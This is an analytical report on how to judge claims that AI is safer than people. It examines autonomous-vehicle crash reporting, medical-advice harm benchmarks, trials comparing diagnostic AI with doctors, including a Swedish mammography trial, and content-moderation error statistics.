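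A crash count can also include a crash but leave out the most important part of it. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the car's detection system failed to register that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet. She had life-threatening injuries and later reached a multimillion-dollar settlement with General Motors, as reported in Bend Bulletin's *Cruise admits to filing false report to sway federal probe*.

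A crash count would record this as one crash with a serious injury, and would probably have recorded the same thing if the car had stayed where it first stopped. A severity-weighted rate couldn't separate the dragging from the first impact either, because federal reports record only the worst injury. But the two are very different evidence about the software. Another driver set off the first impact, and an attentive person might not have avoided it. Moving again was the system's own mistake, and a person who had just run someone over would be unlikely to make it.

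Only a written description could have shown the difference, and Cruise left the dragging out of both its first written report to NHTSA and another ten days after the crash. On a video call with the agency the morning after the crash, employees summarized it without mentioning the dragging, and the part of the video that showed the dragging didn't play because of technical problems. Cruise did give the agency a copy of the video that day. In November 2024 the company admitted to filing a false record and agreed to a $500,000 fine and three years of conditions in return for a deferred prosecution.

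The omission would not have changed Cruise's crash rate, but it would have misled anyone who relied on operators' descriptions to judge what the cars did wrong. Both Jang and the IIHS researchers relied on such descriptions to classify crashes.

### Medical advice that could cause harm

Medical advice is harder to grade than crashes because bad advice often causes no visible event. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had specialists judge how much harm each piece of advice could do. They started with 100 cases based on written questions that Stanford doctors had sent to specialists in ten fields, from allergy to neurology. They then added ten versions of each case, changing details that shouldn't affect the advice, for a total of 1,100 tasks.

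For each case, the researchers listed the things a doctor might plausibly do, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for a total of 4,249 actions. Three physicians independently rated each action from 1 to 9. A doctor should take any action rated 7 or higher, so leaving it out is an error of omission. Recommending an action rated 3 or lower is an error of commission. Errors are severe for actions rated 9 or 1, moderate for 8 or 2, and mild for 7 or 3. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it as severe.

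In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a dangerous reaction to an infusion of a cancer drug, and her doctor asked whether she could continue. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist, and its answer was graded as having no errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested continuing the drug with preventive medication and a slower infusion, which Wu and colleagues present as a weaker answer.

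The 2026 version tested 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Their advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Giving no advice could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so the worst system avoided about a third of that potential harm and the best avoided over nine-tenths.

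"Up to 24.6%" is therefore the result for the worst of 24 systems. It may also be too high, since the language model grader often scored an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Results for versions of the same case were strongly correlated, so the 1,100 tasks provide about as much information as 120 to 180 independent cases. Wu and colleagues allow for this in their confidence intervals.

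### Physicians, AI and the two together

To compare AI with people, Wu and colleagues ran a randomized study of 101 generalist physicians. Each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The outcome was a score that combines precision, the weighted share of recommendations that the specialists considered appropriate, with recall, the weighted share of appropriate actions that the plan included:

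F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A plan with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5 scores 0.64, so a cautious plan that leaves out half of what the patient needs does poorly.

Physicians scored higher when they had access to AI, but still below many AI systems working alone. In cases where they used the assistant, they exchanged only 1.8 messages with it on average, and they often left out good suggestions it had made. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and GPT-5.4 as they had used it. Nobody wrote those combined plans, so this is an estimate of what teamwork could achieve.

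The randomization supports the finding that access to AI improved the physicians' plans. The comparison between physicians and AI alone is less reliable. Eight language models drafted the list of possible actions, and a physician's good idea that wasn't on the list would have earned no credit. Many omissions concerned counseling and follow-up, which a busy doctor may do without writing down. However, the physicians received nearly the same instructions as the models, including a request for completeness.

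The weights are also open to question. Mild, moderate and severe errors count in the ratio 1 to 8 to 24. Wu and colleagues chose those numbers because nearby weights would rank the models in much the same order, which isn't evidence that a severe error is three times as bad as a moderate one. The specialists' 95.5% agreement doesn't establish this either, because ratings of 7, 8 and 9 count as agreement even though they stand for mild, moderate and severe harm. The specialists agreed much more on which actions to take than on how harmful it would be to omit them.

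Other medical benchmarks rely on judgment even more openly. In *No-Harm-Jury*, five language models scored answers on seven kinds of harm, weighted from 0.25 for misinformation down to 0.05 for promoting pseudoscience and similar errors. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) set the weights themselves and recommend that a panel of clinicians and ethicists check them.

The most serious objection to NOHARM is that it measures potential harm, as judged by experts. For a patient to suffer, a doctor has to follow the bad advice, the mistake has to go uncorrected, and the feared outcome has to occur. If doctors followed half of the dangerous advice and a twentieth of those cases ended in severe injury (both figures invented), potential harm in 24.6% of cases would lead to actual harm in about 0.6%. Wu and colleagues say that their rates describe a selected set of cases and aren't rates of real clinical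 events. The benchmark is better suited to comparing AI systems with one another, but even then a system whose mistakes are easy to spot might do less damage than its score implies.

### Missed cancers and unnecessary biopsies

A diagnostic test that catches more disease usually raises more false alarms. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers*, explain how to put missed disease and false alarms on one scale. In their example, 25 of 100 men with a suspicious blood test have a dangerous prostate cancer. Doing a biopsy on every man finds all 25 cancers but leads to 75 unnecessary biopsies. Using a new marker to decide who needs one finds 22 cancers, with 50 unnecessary biopsies.

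To compare the two policies, a doctor has to say how many biopsies are worth doing to find one cancer. If the answer is 10, then finding one cancer justifies nine unnecessary biopsies, and each unnecessary biopsy counts as a ninth of a cancer found:

net benefit = (cancers found − unnecessary biopsies × exchange rate) ÷ patients

Biopsy for everyone: (25 − 75 × 1/9) ÷ 100 = 16.7%

Biopsy by marker: (22 − 50 × 1/9) ÷ 100 = 16.4%

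Biopsying everyone is slightly better. A net benefit of 16.7% is as good as finding 16.7 cancers per 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies.

| Most biopsies worth doing to find one cancer | Exchange rate | Biopsy for everyone | Biopsy by marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1/19 | 21.1% | 19.4% |
| 10 | 1/9 | 16.7% | 16.4% |
| 5 | 1/4 | 6.3% | 9.5% |

Using the marker misses 3 cancers and spares 25 men a biopsy, or 8.3 men per missed cancer. This is the better policy only for someone who thinks a missed cancer is less bad than 8.3 unnecessary biopsies. Vickers and colleagues accept that this exchange rate is subjective and recommend plotting the result over the range that reasonable doctors and patients might choose. The same approach would work for the weights on crashes.

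Net benefit also accounts for false alarms, which were missing from the earlier invented claim that software halves missed cancers by finding 90% of them instead of 80%. Among 1,000 women of whom 10 have cancer, the software finds nine cancers and the radiologists find eight. If a doctor would recall up to 20 women to find one cancer, the software is better only if it causes fewer than 19 extra false alarms among the 990 healthy women. This means its specificity could be at most 1.9 percentage points lower than the radiologists'.

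The calculation treats all missed cancers as equally bad. Vickers and colleagues limit that problem by counting only high-grade tumors, because low-grade ones don't need treatment. If a study counted both equally, software could raise its net benefit by finding tumors that would never have hurt anyone.

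## Do tests against doctors show that AI diagnosis is safer?

Many claims that AI diagnoses better than doctors come from studies in which no patient's care depended on the answer. In the studies furthest from practice, doctors and software read the same written case and name the disease. In reader studies, they interpret stored scans whose diagnoses the researchers already know. Observational studies follow AI in working clinics, where other things may differ between patients whose care involves AI and those whose care doesn't. Randomized trials remove that problem by randomly choosing which patients get AI-assisted care.

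### Four times as accurate on very hard cases

In 2025, Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* reported that a diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, was more than four times as accurate as a group of experienced doctors. The system has one language model play a panel of five doctors, including one who chooses tests and one who argues against the leading diagnosis.

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) tested doctors and AI on 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case began with two or three sentences about a patient. The doctor or AI could ask questions and order tests before committing to a diagnosis. A second language model answered from the full case file and invented plausible results for tests the file didn't mention. A third judged whether the diagnosis was right.

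MAI-DxO got 80% of the cases right in one setup and 85.5% when configured for maximum accuracy. The 21 doctors averaged 19.9%, and the best of them scored 41%.

The journal chooses these cases because they are difficult and instructive. Seventeen of the doctors worked in primary care and the other four were hospital generalists, who would normally refer many such patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues told the doctors not to use search engines, language models or other online sources because the answers are online, but doctors at work can look things up and ask colleagues.

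The cases also included no healthy patients, so the study couldn't measure false alarms. A system that flagged a possible rare disease for every headache might do well on this test but, in practice, send thousands of healthy people for scans.

A newer version of the study appeared in *Science* in October 2026. According to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026), it added 325 emergency department admissions and doctors who could consult reference materials. The Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) gives the score for doctors without reference materials.

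| Cases | AI correct | Doctors correct | AI's accuracy ÷ doctors' | AI's wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal cases, doctors without references | 83% | 22% | 3.8 | 78% fewer |
| Journal cases, doctors with references | 83% | 36% | 2.3 | 74% fewer |
| Emergency admissions | 80% | 47% | 1.7 | 63% fewer |

The accuracy ratio falls by more than half from the first row to the last, but the reduction in wrong diagnoses changes much less. Wrong diagnoses are the better measure of safety because they can hurt patients. By that measure, the AI has a large advantage in all three rows.

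Still, this was a simulation, and WFMD's *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) points out that the doctors weren't specialists working together. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

Doctors' scores depend heavily on the cases they are given. In *Artificial intelligence vs. emergency physicians*, a study of emergency department cases, expert physicians got 92% right and three versions of ChatGPT got 97% to 99%. Even perfect software could be only 1.09 times as accurate as those physicians. Microsoft's software could be "four times as accurate" as doctors only because the doctors in Microsoft's test scored so low.

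### Averaging the studies

Combining studies doesn't remove the faults they share. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025) pooled 83 studies of language models and similar AI published up to June 2024. The models averaged 52.1% accuracy. Expert physicians were 15.8 percentage points more accurate (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 27.1).

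Non-expert physicians were 0.6 points more accurate than the AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. This does not show that AI matches non-expert doctors, because the confidence interval runs from 14.5 points in the AI's favor to 15.7 points in the doctors' favor. The data are compatible with either side being much better.

Only 17 of the 83 studies compared AI with physicians. Takita and colleagues rated 76% of the studies at high risk of bias, mainly because the test sets were small and nobody outside the AI companies knew whether the training data included the test cases. Most of the studies tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so the average is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

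Microsoft's study guarded better than most against the risk that the models had seen the test cases in training. It held back the 56 newest cases, most of them published after the models' training data ended, and MAI-DxO did about as well on those as on the rest.

### Randomizing doctors instead of patients

In some studies, researchers randomly assign doctors to work through written cases with or without access to AI. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes one such trial from 2024 with 50 physicians. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to a language model and 74% for those without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model working alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access to it.

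So a model can beat doctors on a test yet barely improve their work, because the doctors have to recognize which of its suggestions are right. Access to AI did help the physicians in the NOHARM study, but they too left out many of its good suggestions.

Random assignment makes the two groups of doctors comparable, but it doesn't make the cases realistic or the doctors typical. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) describes a trial that recruited doctors through social media links over five days in January 2026. The researchers calculated that 35 doctors per group would be enough to detect a 16-point difference in diagnostic performance. Doctors who respond to such a link may be more enthusiastic about AI than their colleagues, and a trial this small can detect only large effects.

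### Scans with known answers

Reader studies use real scans, but researchers choose which ones. If 10 in 1,000 women have breast cancer, a random set of 1,000 mammograms contains too few cancers to measure sensitivity well, so researchers add more mammograms from women with cancer. In the invented example below, software has 95% sensitivity and 85% specificity, and radiologists have 85% sensitivity and 93% specificity.

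| | Software: missed | Software: false alarms | Software: all errors | Radiologists: missed | Radiologists: false alarms | Radiologists: all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study: 500 cancers in 1,000 scans | 25 | 75 | 100 | 75 | 35 | 110 |
| Screening: 100 cancers in 10,000 scans | 5 | 1,485 | 1,490 | 15 | 693 | 708 |

The software makes 9% fewer errors than doctors in the study but more than twice as many in screening, though sensitivity and specificity haven't changed for either. Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately, instead of a single accuracy score, avoids this problem.

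A test set with an unrepresentative mix of cancers can give a misleading estimate of how many the software will catch in a clinic. Suppose software catches 95% of obvious tumors and 60% of subtle ones. Its sensitivity is 91.5% in a test set where 90% of the tumors are obvious, but 77.5% in a clinic where only half are.

Radiologists may also read scans differently in a study than in a clinic. They know that many of the scans show disease and that no patient will suffer if they are wrong, and they often work without the earlier scans and medical history they would normally use. In an experiment that Gur and colleagues published in 2008, nine radiologists interpreted mammograms more accurately at work than in the laboratory. A study that underestimates radiologists' accuracy will make software look better by comparison.

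### Who decides the right answer?

A reference standard set by doctors can hide mistakes that doctors tend to share. Suppose two doctors read the same 100 scans and each get 20 wrong, but 15 of those mistakes are on the same scans. If one doctor's readings serve as the right answers, the other doctor scores 90%, because they disagree on only 10 scans. Software that gets only 10 scans wrong would score about 74% if its mistakes were unrelated to the doctors' mistakes.

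*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared seven language models with physicians' own urgency scores for 39,375 emergency patients. None of the models agreed with the physicians closely enough to be suitable to be used alone. That is a reasonable warning for a hospital that trusts its physicians' scores, but it can't show whether the models were less safe than the physicians, because the study counted every disagreement as the model's mistake. A safety comparison would need data on which patients deteriorated.

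### Checking only the people somebody flagged

A biopsy is a better reference standard than an opinion, but doctors don't biopsy people who seem healthy. Verification bias arises when a patient's chance of getting the definitive test depends on the result of the test being evaluated.

Suppose software screens 10,000 people, 100 of whom have a disease. Everyone it flags gets a biopsy, but only one in ten of the others does.

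| | Flagged | Not flagged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with the disease | 70 | 30 | Sensitivity 70% |
| Those with the disease who had a biopsy | 70 | 3 | Apparent sensitivity 96% |
| Everyone without the disease | 500 | 9,400 | Specificity 95% |
| Those without the disease who had a biopsy | 500 | 940 | Apparent specificity 65% |

The software misses 30 people, but the biopsies reveal only 3 of them, so its sensitivity appears to be 96% instead of 70%. If no unflagged people had biopsies, it would appear to be 100%. Researchers can correct the error by dividing the number of missed cases found by the share of unflagged people tested (3 ÷ 0.1 = 30), provided those people were chosen at random. The correction is much less certain when doctors choose whom to test.

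The same bias can favor doctors. If an archive records cancer only in patients whom radiologists recalled, the radiologists seem never to have missed a cancer, and any cancer that only the software noticed counts as a false alarm. Following all patients for a year or two helps, because many missed cancers cause symptoms in that time.

### AI in working clinics

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), Google researchers and doctors at Beth Israel Deaconess had 100 patients describe their symptoms to a chatbot called AMIE up to five days before an urgent primary care appointment. Ninety-eight of them then saw a clinician. Eight weeks later, three doctors who hadn't seen AMIE's answers determined each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records.

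That diagnosis was on AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities for 88 of the 98 patients (90%). It was among the first three for 73 (75%) and at the top for 55 (56%).

The final diagnoses weren't fully independent of AMIE. The patients' clinicians received its list before the appointment, and for 52 patients no test confirmed the diagnosis. A clinician who adopted AMIE's suggestion could have made it the final diagnosis that AMIE was scored against. AMIE tended to be more accurate for those 52 patients, though their complaints may have been easier to recognize.

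Physicians also rated AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans against the clinicians', without being told which was which. Their ratings showed no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had the advantage of seeing the patient, and many had also read AMIE's list. Finding no significant difference among 98 patients doesn't establish that AMIE was as safe, especially because the researchers hadn't specified how large a difference would matter.

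A doctor watched every conversation and never had to stop one. With no stops in 100 conversations, the 95% upper bound on the rate of stops is about 3% (3 ÷ 100). The study also excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints, which are among the situations where bad advice could do the most harm.

In another study of real patients, doctors did much better than the AI systems. In *Evaluation of large language models in a pulmonology outpatient clinic*, the doctors' initial diagnosis matched the reference diagnosis for 109 of 120 lung patients (91%). ChatGPT-5.2 matched it for 78 (65%), Microsoft Copilot for 76 (63%) and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for 58 (48%).

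The models worked from structured notes and chest X-rays, while the doctors could talk to the patients and examine them. A final diagnosis also often builds on the first doctor's suspicion, which would favor the doctors, just as sharing AMIE's list may have favored AMIE. Neither of the doctors' advantages seems likely to explain a gap of 26 points or more. But these models were general-purpose chatbots answering from a prepared summary, while Microsoft's system could ask for more information, so the two results don't contradict each other.

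When clinicians choose whether to consult AI, the patients they ask about may differ from the rest, much as Tesla drivers may use FSD on easier trips. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a tool at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, whose first version gave feedback only when a clinician asked for it. If clinicians asked mostly about puzzling patients, visits involving the AI could contain more errors than other visits even if the AI was helping. The next version checked clinicians' decisions automatically during visits, which makes it easier to compare clinicians who have the tool with clinicians who don't.

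### The Swedish mammography trial

Better evidence comes from breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to screening with or without AI support.

In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two of them read it. The main outcome was interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a screening that didn't find them and the next one, or within two years of the last screening. Radiologists missed some of these cancers, while other cancers grew after the screening.

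The table combines the results with group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* and cancer counts from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
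| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Randomization avoids most of the problems described so far. The women in the two groups differed only by chance, the radiologists were doing their ordinary work, and the researchers looked for missed cancers the same way in both groups.

### Why "not worse" doesn't mean "fewer"

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI support (a rate ratio of 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18). The true effect could therefore be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. If AI support made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time.

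MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, meaning it was designed to show that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin was 20%, so the upper end of the interval had to be below 1.20. It was 1.18, so the trial showed non-inferiority.

The trial narrowly passed its main test. By the usual approximation, two more interval cancers in the AI group, 84 instead of 82, would have raised the upper limit to about 1.21, and the trial would have failed. Showing that the AI group had fewer interval cancers would have required an upper limit below 1. If the true reduction is 12%, a trial would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

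Because interval cancers are rare, a margin of 20% amounts to only about 3.5 extra cases per 10,000 women. The observed difference was about 2 fewer cases per 10,000, with a confidence interval from 7 fewer to 3 more. Whether a risk of up to 3 more is acceptable depends partly on what a health service gains in return, which in this case was 44% less reading for radiologists.

Lund University headlined its announcement "Fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the women in the trial but goes further than the main result supports. The university also reported 27% fewer interval cancers of aggressive subtypes (43 cases against 59), but the confidence interval runs from roughly 51% fewer to 8% more. Gommers and colleagues present these subgroup figures only as descriptive.

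The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), and false alarms didn't increase. In each group, about 15 of every 1,000 women without cancer were recalled.

None of this shows that AI can replace radiologists, because at least one radiologist was still assigned to every mammogram. The trial compared radiologists with and without AI support. That support included selecting which mammograms needed a second reader, so part of the benefit may come from better directing radiologists' attention. Without the radiologists, the numbers of missed cancers and false alarms could be quite different.

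### Finding more cancers isn't always better

Screening can find cancers that would never have caused symptoms. This is called overdiagnosis, and it harms women through unnecessary surgery, radiation and worry. Nobody can tell which individual cancers are overdiagnosed, since doctors treat almost all of them.

MASAI's figures show why this matters. Sensitivity in the trial was the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published percentages therefore imply the following counts:

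| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 338 | 262 | 76 more |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 | 11 fewer |
| Total | 420 | 355 | 65 more |

If all 76 extra cancers would otherwise have come to light before the next screening, there should have been about 76 fewer interval cancers, but there were only 11 fewer. The other 65 must be some mixture of cancers that would have come to light later, cancers that never would have, and chance differences between the groups. Chance alone would typically make the groups' totals differ by about 28, so it could explain a good part of the gap but probably not all of it.

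The extra cancers also raise the measured sensitivity, because they count as successes whether or not they were dangerous. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers. If each group had 355 dangerous cancers, the AI group's 82 interval cancers would mean a sensitivity of 77%, and its advantage would shrink from about 7 percentage points to 3.

Many of the extra cancers seem to have been worth finding. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which haven't spread into surrounding tissue and are more likely to be harmless. According to Lund University, most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that hadn't reached the lymph nodes. Treating such cancers early can save lives, but some grow too slowly to cause harm.

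The next round of screening would help to separate the explanations. If AI support found dangerous cancers earlier, fewer of them should turn up in that group in the next round. If it mostly found harmless ones, later rounds would show little or no such drop. Only a comparison of deaths could settle the question, and that would take far longer and require many more women.

### When the software decides alone

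The best-known test of AI that works without a doctor is in diabetic eye disease. *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care Offices* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten US sites. Clinic staff photographed their eyes, and the software, IDx-DR, decided whether to refer each person to a specialist. Experts at a separate center determined the correct diagnoses from more detailed images.

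Among the 819 people whose results the researchers could analyze, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%. The targets, fixed in advance, were 85% and 82.5%. The US Food and Drug Administration authorized the system in 2018.

This trial provides much stronger evidence than a reader study, because the patients were in ordinary clinics and everyone was supposed to have the reference test, whatever the software's result. It showed that the software met its accuracy targets, but it had no human benchmark, so it left open whether an eye doctor would have missed fewer cases. For someone who would otherwise have had no eye examination, the relevant comparison may be with no screening, in which every case goes undetected until it causes symptoms.

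Clearing normal chest X-rays is a narrower task for software. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner et al., 2023) tested a commercial tool on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. The tool would clear an X-ray only if it classified it as normal with high confidence, and radiologists would read the rest.

The software correctly held back 1,090 of 1,100 abnormal X-rays, a sensitivity of 99.1%, compared with 72.3% for the radiologists' original reports. It achieved this by clearing only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays. Higher sensitivity alone doesn't show that the software is safer, because even a useless tool that held back every X-ray would have a sensitivity of 100%.

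The comparison also put the radiologists at a disadvantage. The specialists who set the right answers looked for every abnormality, whereas a radiologist writing an ordinary report may leave out a harmless or long-known one. For abnormalities that the researchers considered critical, the radiologists' sensitivity was 93.5% and the software's was 99.8%.

The software would have cleared 130 X-rays in all, including 10 abnormal ones, one of them critical. That record seems promising, but it comes from old X-rays, and no patient went without a radiologist's report because of the software. A randomized trial would have to show what happens to patients when only the software reads their X-rays.

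### What researchers have to report

Readers can spot many of these problems only if researchers describe their methods in full. Under STARD-AI, a reporting standard published in 2025 for studies of the diagnostic accuracy of AI, researchers should report where their data came from and how they selected it, how they established the right answers, which version of the AI they tested, and whether its accuracy differed between groups of patients.

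Under CONSORT-AI, a 2020 guideline for reporting randomized trials of AI systems, researchers should state the software version, how they handled poor-quality or missing inputs, what skills users needed, how the output affected decisions, and what errors the software made. These details would let a hospital see, for instance, whether a trial's results depended on specialists who knew when to overrule the software.

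The model version can matter even within one study. Halfway through the AMIE study, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses were slow. They expected little loss of quality, but the 90% figure combines results from both models. Brodeur and colleagues disclosed the switch, so readers know to ask for each model's results separately.

A comparison can follow a reporting standard and still be unfair. Microsoft's researchers disclosed how they chose the cases and restricted the doctors, but the doctors who scored 20% were generalists working without references on some of the hardest cases in medicine.

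## Do moderation figures show that AI makes fewer harmful mistakes than people?

A social media platform enforcing its rules can leave up posts that break them or take down posts that don't. A claim that AI moderates more safely than people may mean that users see less harmful content, that fewer users wrongly lose posts, or that fewer reviewers have to look at disturbing material. A system can improve on one of these and get worse on another.

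AI and people also rarely judge the same posts. According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), some software limits how fast accounts can post, which stops many bots, and matching tools remove copies of material that Meta has already found to break its rules. Models called classifiers estimate how likely a post is to violate a policy, then remove or demote some posts and send others to human reviewers. In the EU in the first half of 2025, automated tools made 99% of Facebook's spam removals but only 11% of its removals for violence and incitement.

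Large language models are now taking over some of the moderation work done by human reviewers. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that Meta will use fewer contractors to review posts. TikTok is also piloting language models, according to its *Q3 2025 Quarterly Safety Report*.

### Counting removals

TikTok removed 175 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, or about 0.5% of uploads, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. Automation accounted for 87% of the removals. The number of removals rises when moderation improves, but also when users post more harmful videos or the platform wrongly removes more harmless ones.

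Counts of mistakes have a similar problem, because they can fall when a platform simply removes less content. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) records a drop of more than 75% in US enforcement mistakes since the company set out to allow more speech that January. Suppose a platform makes a million removals, 10% of them wrong, then cuts removals to 250,000, still with 10% wrong. Its wrongful removals fall by 75%, from 100,000 to 25,000, although each removal is as likely to be wrong as before.

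Even the number of removals can be uncertain. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared platforms' EU reports for the second half of 2025 with the public database where they must log each decision. TikTok reported 259 million actions taken on its own initiative under its own rules, but the database contained 169 million.

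Platforms also publish a proactive rate, the share of removed content that they found before any user reported it. TikTok's was 99.1% in the last quarter of 2025, and Meta's was 92% for the 159 million scam ads it removed that year. The rate leaves out violating content that was never removed. Suppose two platforms each have 10,000 violating posts. The first finds 990 itself and removes 10 more after reports, for a proactive rate of 99%. The second finds 7,000 itself and removes 2,000 after reports, for a rate of 78%. The first has the higher rate but leaves up 9,000 violating posts, compared with 1,000 on the second.

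### How much harmful content people see

Prevalence, the share of content views that are of violating content, includes the posts that moderation missed. To estimate it, a platform has reviewers label a sample of views. This is the published measure closest to the harm users experience, but it leaves out wrongful removals, so a platform that deleted everything would have a prevalence of zero.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) credits language models with lowering the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose by 0.05 percentage points on both Facebook and Instagram, which Meta attributes to real-world events. Both explanations may be right, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the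 AI from changes in what people post.

Meta was also changing how it measures prevalence. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), published in March, announced that AI would help measure prevalence and that the next reports would reflect this. The fall in nudity appeared in the next report, so some of the fall could come from different labeling, although Meta doesn't suggest this.

Violations are so rare that small changes in labeling can noticeably change their measured prevalence. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta explained that it had changed how it trained reviewers and organized their work. Reviewers would need to label only one view in roughly 2,900 differently to produce an increase of that size.

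### What appeals reveal

Users appealed 165 million moderation decisions under the EU's Digital Services Act in its first two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). People are more likely to appeal when they think the platform made a mistake, so this doesn't mean 30% of all decisions were wrong.

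Facebook's EU figures for the first half of 2025 show how much this matters. The table covers ordinary posts, excluding ads and Marketplace listings.

| Policy area | Removals | Automated | Appeals that succeeded | Restored on appeal, as a share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% | 27% | 1.0% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% | 55% | 7.6% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% | 17% | 4.0% |
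| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% | 12% | 2.5% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% | 16% | 2.8% |
| All areas | 23.8 million | 81% | 35% | 3.3% |

If Meta judged the appeals correctly, about 3.3% of the removals were wrong and later reversed. If the removals that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the share of wrong removals would be 35%. The true error rate is probably between these figures. Meta later sampled removals worldwide and found that about 10% were wrong, three times the share that Facebook restored on appeal in the EU.

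The differences in the table may come from the type of content and the people who posted it, rather than from who made the decision. Appeals succeed more often for nudity, where automation makes most of the removals, than for bullying, where people make most of them. That comparison alone suggests that AI makes more mistakes, but spam is even more automated than nudity and has the lowest share of restored posts. Users appealed 23% of bullying removals and under 4% of spam removals, perhaps because many spammers don't appeal.

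Meta also publishes an automation overturn rate, the share of automated actions it later reverses. It was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined. Meta calls this a rough indicator of accuracy, because some restored posts weren't mistakes and some mistakes are never restored. The report gives no matching rate for human decisions.

People can also appeal when a platform leaves up something they reported. Facebook received 1.9 million such complaints about ordinary posts in the EU in the same six months and removed the post in about 10% of cases. Outside reviewers disagree with platforms much more often in the disputes that reach them. Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body that hears disputes about six platforms. Over the year covered by its *Transparency Report* (2026), it disagreed with the platform in 52% of the cases it reviewed about removed content and 63% of those about content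 left up.

Those percentages come from cases that people and organizations chose to bring, so they aren't error rates for moderation as a whole. They also don't separate AI's decisions from people's. And they exclude 7,378 cases that the body decided in the user's favor without reviewing the content, because the platform hadn't supplied it. Including those cases would raise the overall overturn rate from 59% to 88%.

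### The same judgment on different posts

Precision is the share of removals that are correct, and it depends heavily on which posts are reviewed. Suppose AI and human reviewers are equally good, each with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity. The AI scans a million posts, of which 0.1% violate policy. The human reviewers see a filtered queue of 1,000 posts, of which half violate policy.

| | AI scanning all posts | People reviewing the queue |
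|---|---|---|
| Violating posts | 1,000 | 500 |
| Correct removals | 950 | 475 |
| Wrongful removals | 9,990 | 5 |
| Precision | 8.7% | 99.0% |

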